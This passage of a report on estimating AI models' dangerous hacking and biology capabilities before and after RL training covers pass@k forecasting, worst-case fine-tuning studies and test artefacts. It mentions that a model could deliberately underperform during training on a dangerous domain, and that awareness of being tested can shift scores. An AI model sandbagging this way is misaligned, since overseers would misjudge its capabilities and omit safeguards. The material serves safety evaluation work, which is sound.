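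According to Epoch AI, some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 relied on results from the early checkpoint, while others relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum. The institute tested the model shortly before release, but its first results still understated the capabilities of the version that Anthropic gave its partners.

Nobody has said publicly what training took place between the two checkpoints, so this does not prove that more RL caused the gain. But it is a clear example of a late checkpoint being a poor substitute for the finished model in an evaluation. The institute concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model.

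### The frontier in December 2026

The strongest models have since far exceeded these results. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the full report, says that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and that its designers did not deliberately plant a way in, so the models had to find one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, no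 defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

Scores on the older benchmarks are also approaching the maximum. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the scores OpenAI published, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym amount to 17.5%, though the test conditions may have differed. On a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, so its perfect score on older bugs does not mean that it can exploit any bug in V8.

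Critical is OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking. A model reaches it if it can develop working exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the new model was at Critical.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy had no defenders to evade, so the institute's result provides little evidence about that skill.

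Like the comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, these results come from finished models, so they can't show which part of training caused the gain. But they show that tests of separate skills can be poor predictors of success in a complete attack. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% for attacking networks and 85% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol never took over Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra did every time. A developer who repeats only the short tests after an RL run could see a gain of a few points and miss a change of this size, so the repeated tests should include at least one complete attack simulation.

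## Estimating a model's later skill from a checkpoint taken before RL

Full attack simulations and studies with human participants take a long time, so developers may have to plan a model's safeguards using only results from before its RL run. The pre-RL pass@1 score is a poor forecast of later skill, because RL is meant to raise such scores. Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is often a better guide. But researchers disagree about how far RL can take a model beyond what it could already do in many attempts.

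### Whether RL adds skills or makes existing ones reliable

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL models with their starting checkpoints on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting checkpoints overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version.

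Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's success on hard problems. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. They concluded that current RL makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ways to reason.

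*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. But it already succeeded on 23.5% of attempts on average, so these problems were not a demanding test of whether RL can add skills.

Other experiments found skills that the starting model barely showed, if at all. ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), this long run uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's capabilities. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result.

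*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a more controlled test with the number game Countdown. The researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with longer puzzles built on that form. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely used them on puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. It learned to use the missing form through RL on the remaining puzzles. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models trained on families of programming problems that the original models had failed on every attempt. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%.

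These results may conflict less than they seem to. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well. Many of the studies that found new skills used artificial tasks that pretraining hardly covers. Pretraining could cover a dangerous skill well or poorly. It probably includes plenty of short hacking puzzles but few complete records of an attack on a company network.

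### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to make the disagreement precise. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Training that makes those behaviours more reliable is capability elicitation, and training that brings new behaviours within reach is capability creation. (This differs from elicitation by testers.)

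Their account of elicitation starts from RL with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If training reaches its ideal end point, the probability of each answer is proportional to

P(answer before RL) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1% and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. With β = 0.2, RL multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^5, or about 148, and its probability becomes 13%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the probability becomes 96%. A score can therefore jump from almost nothing to almost perfect through elicitation alone. A tester who made several thousand attempts before the run would very likely have seen the right answer.

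Li and Liu contrast this with a behaviour that depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling rarely completes. They argue that reaching it requires changing how the model generates attempts, such as by adding search, tools, or rewards for partial progress. RL can't reinforce a behaviour that the model never produces and the training data never demonstrates.

Whether a behaviour seems new after RL depends partly on how many attempts were sampled beforehand, and an RL run makes far more attempts than most tests. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' mathematics run, the model made about 1.6 million attempts. A useful behaviour that appeared once in 10,000 attempts would have turned up about 160 times. A tester who made 64 attempts at a problem would almost certainly have missed it and might later describe it as a new skill.

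Pre-RL pass@1 understates later pass@1 whenever RL helps, whether RL only makes existing skills reliable or also creates new ones. In the first case, a tester can correct for this by measuring pass@k before RL with a large enough k. In the second, no number of attempts before the run is sure to reveal the new skills.

### Three worked estimates

Suppose a checkpoint's average pass@1 is 2%. If it has a 2% chance of success on every task, its pass@32 is 1 − 0.98^32, or about 48%. If it always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@32 is also 2%. In the first case RL can reinforce successes on every task, but in the second it can only reinforce them on tasks the model already solves every time. Testers therefore need to record the number of successes on each task as well as the average.

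They can then estimate pass@k for a task from n attempts, of which c succeeded, with a standard formula that Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, also use:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. One success in 64 attempts gives a pass@32 of 50%, because half of all sets of 32 attempts include the successful one. If no attempt succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, or about 4.6% for 64 attempts.

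The second estimate concerns a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If the model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the task 0.08% of the time (0.7^20). If RL raises per-step success to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. A tester who made 32 attempts before the run would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one success, and would have needed about 560 attempts for pass@k to reach 36%.

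Testers can learn more from such a task by starting the model partway through. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes giving a model the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. With the first 15 steps done, the model in the example would complete the last five 17% of the time (0.7^5), so a few dozen attempts would give a rough estimate of its success rate per step. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but in a real attack, one especially difficult step might matter more than all the others.

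In the third case, nobody can tell which attempt is right. Someone who picks one of 32 answers at random does no better than pass@1, however high pass@32 is. Yue and colleagues therefore use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning and say that it does not measure practical usefulness. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing alone gives a pass@16 of 99%. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 36.7% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, in one attempt, 91.1% in 16, and 100% in 1,024.

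The lack of a checker matters less for a forecast if the RL run supplies one. In the factual recall experiments, a grader rewarded correct answers, and one or two attempts after RL were about as good as 16 to 32 before it. But for a spillover gain, no grader checks the dangerous skill directly, so pass@k is more likely to overestimate what the model will do reliably after RL.

### How well pass@k has predicted real results

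Experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues allow a rough check. The table compares Qwen3-14B-Base's scores (in percent) before RL with its pass@1 after 200 steps of training on mathematics, with or without added coding problems.

| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@4 before | Pass@16 before | Pass@1 after mathematics | Pass@1 after mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 86.2 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
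| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 32.3 | 51.4 | 33.5 | 44.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 22.8 | 33.2 | 24.0 | 31.2 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 32.3 | 42.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 |

After the mathematics run, pass@1 was within about 1 point of the pass@4 measured before RL on four of the five tests. Adding code raised the results, but they all stayed below the pass@16 from before RL. Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already instruction-tuned, gained less. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 24% to 28%, below its pass@4 of 39% before RL.

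Larger values of k would have greatly overestimated the model's later skill. Qwen's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 90% before RL, more than twice its pass@1 after RL on either training mix. Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 before RL was more than 40 points higher than pass@1 after it for all six RL algorithms they tried.

Averages can also hide large gains on single tasks, such as the BoxNet problem that Gemma failed 1,024 times before RL and usually solved afterwards. If one such task were a complete attack on a power station, evaluators could forecast the average score correctly and still miss that the model had learned to carry out the attack.

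Qu's experiment shows how pass@k can fail as an upper estimate. It used two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Qu taught three small models each operation separately, then gave some copies 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All the copies then received the same RL training on combined problems.

| Model | Combined examples | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
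|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 | 53.3 | 86.8 |

Wherever RL raised pass@1, it ended up higher than pass@64 had been before the run. The opposite happened in Qwen3-14B-Base, probably because here RL rewarded exactly the skill under test and the problems were all very similar. Once a model had learned to combine the operations on a few problems, it could do so on many others. A developer whose RL run rewards tasks close to the dangerous ones should therefore not treat pre-RL pass@k as a ceiling on later skill.

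The three rows with no combined examples are especially hard to forecast from. Before RL, all three models scored zero in 64 attempts per problem, but two gained nothing from RL and the third, Gemma, reached 47.6%. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once before RL. If the 150 test problems were equally hard, a model with a skill that rare would solve none of them about 64% of the time.

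Testing the operations separately also failed to predict which models would gain from RL. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly before RL, but two of them gained nothing. Other copies had seen the second operation only inside combined problems and failed nearly every question about it alone. But when Qu gave those copies 300 combined examples, RL raised their pass@1 on combined problems from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL likewise taught models to solve longer chains of problems only if their SFT data had included some short chains. Its results conflict with an earlier study in which RL taught models to combine skills without such examples.

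Pass@k has a better record at ranking checkpoints. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of two models, with 8 and 12 billion weights, on different mathematics data and then trained them with RL. The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after RL, where 1 means a perfect match, was 0.69 to 0.78 for rankings by pass@1 and 0.92 to 0.98 for rankings by pass@64. Extra SFT on the same examples could raise a checkpoint's score but make it worse after RL, so the checkpoint with the best test score may not become the most capable.

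Kang and colleagues suggest predicting actual scores by running RL on a few checkpoints and fitting a line that relates pass@64 before RL to pass@1 after it. A developer with records from previous RL runs could fit a similar line for a hacking test. Kang and colleagues studied only mathematics, the subject that RL rewarded, so a line fitted to mathematics scores might not predict gains in skills that RL did not reward.

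### Forecasting from the early part of a run

A developer can also test checkpoints during the RL run and extrapolate from them. Khatri and colleagues fitted this S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solved:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R0 is the starting score, and A is the score at which progress levels off. Cmid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

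"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" describes RL runs, the largest of which trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the pass rate would level off at 64.5%, and it levelled off near 65%. A power law, the kind of curve researchers usually fit to pretraining, predicted an implausible ceiling of 100% from the same results.

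This forecast was easier than it sounds because the curve had already begun to flatten by 50,000 hours. The fitted values of B (1.70) and Cmid (10,909 hours) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by then and would make 98% by 100,000 hours. The result therefore does not show that a developer could have predicted the ceiling from the first few thousand hours. Khatri and colleagues left out the first 1,500 hours because early results often departed from the curve.

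The forecasts also require that training stay stable and that the method not change partway through. The team's version of a common GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Changing the numerical precision of one part of the model raised the predicted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final score, so a forecast made before such a change could be too low.

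Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems from the same dataset as the training problems, which is the more serious limitation for dangerous capabilities. In runs that used fewer problems per step, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. A smooth training curve is therefore weak evidence about a skill outside the training data.

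Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by fitting curves to Qwen's scores on several benchmarks up to step 200, then continuing training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the estimated ceiling after training on mathematics and code was 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. Both estimates used the same scores, so the data evidently could not determine the ceiling.

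Sudden gains are even harder to forecast. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, reward stayed near zero for a long period, and a curve fitted during that period would have predicted almost no progress. Scores can also jump unexpectedly on tests that count only complete attacks, so developers should also track how many steps each checkpoint completes.

### Whether to test the base model at all

Some safety researchers favour testing base models because RLHF might teach a model to stop showing a skill without removing it. This concern is reasonable for biological weapons and cybercrime, where developers train models to refuse. It applies less to software engineering or work as an agent, since developers reward models for doing those well.

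The main objection is that base models tend to do badly on long, open-ended tasks, even with careful prompts, so a low score might be a poor guide to what the model could do after RL. Testing a helpful-only version of the finished model is a better way to find hidden skills, because that version avoids most refusals and keeps whatever skills RL added.

Testing the base model still makes sense if a developer plans to publish its weights, since others could then apply RL to it. Testing it can also help explain where a skill came from. Testers should allow many attempts, because Yue and colleagues found that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers but eventually produced correct ones. A forecast from a weak base model will still be uncertain. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which applied RL to checkpoints taken partway through pretraining, found that RL reliably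 expanded what a model could do only if the model was large enough and had suitable pretraining data.

### Turning the results into a range

The checkpoint from immediately before the RL run is the best baseline for most decisions about retesting. A developer can use its results to estimate a rough range for the model's skill after RL, as follows.

1. Run each task at least 16 times, and preferably 64, with the tools and time limits planned for the finished model. Use a helpful-only version if the checkpoint refuses, and record the number of successes on each task.
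2. Use pass@1 as the lower end. RL sometimes reduces it, but a safety decision should not rely on that.
3. Use pass@16 as a provisional upper end if the run is short and rewards other subjects. It was high enough for the average scores in the experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, but those covered only two fairly small models. Records from the developer's own earlier runs are a better basis for choosing k.
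4. For long tasks, estimate success per step, then calculate the completion rate if RL cut the failure rate by half or more.
5. Compare the upper end with the alarm level, and revise the range as results from later checkpoints arrive.

Suppose a developer runs 50 hacking tasks 32 times each. The checkpoint succeeds about 80% of the time on 10 tasks, about 5% of the time on 15, and never on the other 25. Its pass@1 is 17.5% and its pass@16 is about 37%. If the alarm level is 40%, the range between these scores falls just short of it, but pass@32 would exceed it at about 44%. The decision then depends on which k the developer uses, and there isn't enough evidence to choose one, so the developer should plan to test the finished model. The 25 unsolved tasks are another reason to test it, because they add nothing to either end of the range. If RL made the model reliable on five of them, its score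 would rise by 10 percentage points.

Sometimes the developer cannot defend any upper end for the forecast. This happens when the checkpoint fails every attempt at the tasks that matter most, since Qu's three models all started at zero and ended with very different results. It also happens when the run rewards the dangerous skill or something very close to it, or lasts much longer than any run the developer has records for. A forecast based on pass@k is also unreliable if the developer adds new tools or fine-tunes the model on answers from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of fine-tuning, unlike RL, clearly extended what a model could solve in many attempts. If the alarm level depends on a study with human participants, the developer cannot tell from the model's repeated attempts alone how much more it would help participants after RL.

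## Training a copy of the model on the dangerous domain to find its upper limit

When test results from before an RL run can't support an upper estimate of the model's capability, a developer can use RL to train a copy on the dangerous skill under secure conditions, then test the copy. This measures the capability instead of forecasting it, but only for one training budget and one set of training tasks. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's from August 2025, before it released the weights of GPT-OSS-120B. Extra training on hacking barely improved that model. But the model had already had a great deal of RL, so the result is weak evidence on whether tests from before that RL could have been relied on.

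### What OpenAI wanted to know

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train it further, and the developer can't monitor that training or withdraw the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how capable a determined attacker could make GPT-OSS-120B in biology and hacking. They left out the third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because the model was far below the alarm level and a little more training seemed unlikely to close the gap.

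The imagined attacker has technical skill, good RL software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. The team played this role using OpenAI's own RL system, which few real attackers could match. It made one helpful-only copy, a second with further RL on biology and web browsing, and a third with further RL on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string.

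The team compared the trained copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, its threshold for concern in both domains. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Copies that did worse than o3 were presumably below High too. The team also compared the copies with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether the release would add much to what attackers could already download.

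### Biology results

The table compares the biology-trained copy with human experts and o3. The expert scores come from the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For tacit knowledge, the lower expert score is that of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the higher one is the score of the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Expert score | Copy compared with experts | Copy compared with o3 |
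|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | about 20% | higher | lower |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% and 80% | between the two | 1 point higher |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 54% | lower | lower |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | lower | lower |

The copy had extensive knowledge of dangerous biology but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after the team added training data aimed at this weakness. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. These results left a fairly small margin below the High level in biology, because o3 was close to that level and OpenAI had recently begun treating another model, ChatGPT agent, as High.

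Most of the improvement came from the copy complying with requests and using a browser, rather than from practice at biology. The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it always refused.

The trained copy was generally more capable than the three open-weight rivals, but the team did not give those models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates the copy's lead. When the team tested the released version without a browser, at least one rival scored about as well on most tests. Two of the three rivals came out during the study, and OpenAI relied on them in concluding that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

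The team also had the model answer each tacit-knowledge question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the score. Voting helps only when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model chooses the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 45% of the time, extra votes make the wrong option more likely to win, even though 32 attempts would almost certainly include the right one. This was a single multiple-choice test, and the result does not carry over to hacking, where an attacker can check each attempt.

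### Hacking results

The team trained the hacking copy on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. On that test, the copy scored slightly higher than the original model, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it was still 3 percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly mattered either, since the trained copy did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as running out of time, mishandling tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. The model had already been trained extensively as a general agent, and training on a few hundred hacking puzzles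 did little to fix its remaining weaknesses.

Other methods, including SFT on successful solutions, added at most four points. To estimate what sheer repetition could achieve, the team fitted this variant of the pass@k formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. With α = 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. With α = 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones, so a model with p = 10% would succeed 65% of the time instead of almost always. By the fitted curve, the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker using a private machine to search public code for flaws could make that many attempts. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

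OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that GPT-OSS-120B did not reach High in either domain even after the extra training. OpenAI then published the weights.

### Why small gains do not vindicate earlier tests

Suppose a model scores 10% on a hacking test before its first RL run, 40% after broad RL, and 43% after further RL on hacking. Testing only before the first run would miss the 30-point gain from broad RL. The GPT-OSS study measured the equivalent of the last step, from 40% to 43%. A reader who saw only that 3-point gain might wrongly conclude that RL hardly affects hacking and that the test before the first run was good enough.

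Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change because the model had already had extensive RL on a broad range of tasks. Their explanation of the hacking result suggests that general training had already taught most of the agent skills that hacking practice might have improved, which is some reason to suspect a large earlier gain. OpenAI could check this by running the same tests on a checkpoint from before the first RL run, but the study did not include one.

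This method may also underestimate the effect of a developer's own next run, because other training could raise the score more than training on the dangerous domain does. If a model's main weaknesses are poor time management and clumsy use of tools, a long run on ordinary software tasks could improve its hacking more than 264 puzzles did. Anthropic's Opus 5 became much better at hacking even though the company had avoided training it on hacking tasks. A developer who trains a copy briefly on hacking and then does a much larger training run on coding could easily end up with a model above the supposed limit.

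RL is also a poor way to add facts that a model never learned. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by restoring that material to the training data than by RL alone. They found one sign that this would not be easy: GPT-OSS-120B did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut back its biology data in the same way. This evidence is indirect because the two models may differ in many other ways.

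Results from specialized biological models are less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering worked in protein models, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes BioRiskEval, a set of tests that uses fine-tuning to see what such models can recover. A developer whose safety argument depends on the model lacking knowledge should therefore try training it on relevant text as well as with RL.

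Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploration Hacking* that a model could in principle underperform on purpose during training on the dangerous domain. A flat learning curve therefore does not prove that the model is incapable.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method before the release. One of them, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an account in October 2025. METR could only make recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and were feasible within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

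METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of errors in published lab procedures. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests then in use, so ProtocolQA seemed likely to decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance, retested all the models, and added training data that resembled the test more closely. In response to other recommendations, it spelled out its assumptions about the attacker and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of skill.

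METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. It rejected a suggestion to use more elaborate agent software in every test because it expected little further gain. It also rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA, an imperfect test of real laboratory troubleshooting, because that would have left a major gap.

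OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. This is a serious gap in an upper-limit test, because outsiders can see that the trained copy scored below o3 on most tests but can't tell how much higher it would have had to score to change the decision.

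METR also noted that the assumptions about the attacker excluded some realistic cases. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, regardless of its legal obligations, and others could build on that version. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but it says its conclusions did not change.

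### How other developers have used the method

The idea has spread further than the full procedure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It argues that tests based on prompts alone give only a lower bound on what someone could get from the weights. It also recommends retesting the affected skills after any material change in training data, post-training methods or tool use, which would cover many new RL runs.

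Thinking Machines Lab used a lighter version of this method before releasing its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities and credits OpenAI with the framework. The company trained helpful-only copies but did not train them on the dangerous tasks, so they can't show how far such training would raise the model's skill. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model posed no risk of material uplift beyond existing open models.

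Outside testers of closed models also tend to use versions with safeguards removed rather than versions with extra training. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of one checkpoint with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. This is a reasonable way to judge how the current model could be misused, since customers can't freely retrain a closed model, but it doesn't help forecast what capabilities OpenAI's next RL run might add.

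Comparisons with rival open models also go out of date quickly. Forkast, a trade news site, reported in July 2026 that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated company network, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. That is slightly better than Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6. A new release that only matched Kimi K3 would look harmless by comparison, but it would be far more capable at hacking than any model in the 2025 study. Wallace and colleagues had warned of this problem and recommended considering absolute risk as well, because a series of small improvements could bring open models to High without any single release standing out.

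### Cost, hazard and the choice of training tasks

A leading laboratory can afford a budget of a million dollars or more, but many of the groups that adapt open models cannot. Data can also be an obstacle, since experts must write suitable tasks in biology. Developers can save money by first estimating the model's later skill without further training, then using this method only in domains where the estimated range comes near the alarm level. They can also test the copy during training and stop early if it passes that level. If its score is still rising when the money runs out, they have found only a lower bound on its limit.

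The copy is a hazard because it has a dangerous skill and complies with anyone's request to use it. Capable attackers could make a similar copy anyway if the model's weights will soon be public, but a copy of a closed model may be the most dangerous version in existence, and a thief could use it without further training. The developer should keep the copy on isolated machines, give access to very few people and delete it once the tests are finished. OpenAI did not release its trained copies and described its methods only in outline. Training on harmless tasks that need similar skills would lower the hazard, but a poor result would then leave more doubt about whether the model could learn the dangerous ones.

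Training tasks should resemble the final test without overlapping it. OpenAI could not report the score of the copy it trained on hacking for college-level challenges, because the copy had practised on them. The tasks should also cover the domain broadly. OpenAI's training set covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, which are among the most valuable to an attacker. Some tasks may be too hard to train on. If a copy never manages to take over a network during training, its score could stay at zero even if a later checkpoint with better general skills would start to succeed.

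The right version to copy depends on whose training the developer wants to anticipate. A developer estimating what outsiders could do with published weights should copy the release version, as OpenAI nearly did in its study. A developer preparing for its own next RL run should copy the checkpoint immediately before that run. If the trained copy passes the alarm level, the developer can have safeguards ready before the main run ends. If it stays well below, the developer has some reason to begin the run without them, but should still test later checkpoints, particularly if the run is much larger than the copy's training.

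## Telling a real gain from an artefact of the test

A change in a model's score after an RL run may not reflect a change in skill. The run may have raised the score by teaching the model to write its answers where the grader looks for them, or later safety training may have lowered it by teaching the model to refuse questions it could answer. Errors that hide a gain are more dangerous than errors that exaggerate one, because they can lead a developer to leave out safeguards that the finished model needs.

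| Source of error | Usual effect on the measured gain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Too large | Regrade both checkpoints' stored answers with one lenient grader |
| Refusals | Too small | Compare helpful-only versions |
| Guesses replacing "I don't know" | Too large | Compare accuracy on questions that both checkpoints attempted |
| Leaked test problems | Usually too large | Use newly written problems |
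| Loopholes in the grader | Too large | Regrade successes with stricter tests |
| Unequal time, tools or attempts | Too large if the finished model gets more | Rerun the baseline under the same conditions |
| Test too easy | Too small | Add harder tasks |
| Awareness of being tested | Either | Change the stated consequences of a high score |

### Answers in the wrong place

Test software usually extracts the answer from a model's response with a small program called an extractor. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained with RL on mathematics put the letter B in a typeset box, as mathematics graders often require. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marked the base model wrong. Over 500 questions,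 the measured gain was 30.6 points with that extractor, but 9.8 points when the same responses were scored with one that also reads answers stated in the text.

Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-weight models on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when Lyu read both models' answers in the same way, so about 82% of the reported gain was a change of format. Using independent language models to read a sample of the responses gave a share of 77%. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt reduced the share only slightly, to 79%. But in a 32-billion-weight pair with a different training recipe, format explained almost none of the gain, so a developer can't subtract a standard correction. A developer can instead regrade stored responses, which needs no new model runs.

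Some spillover gains other researchers have measured on multiple-choice tests may be artefacts of this kind, and the implausible jump on ACPBench looks like an example.

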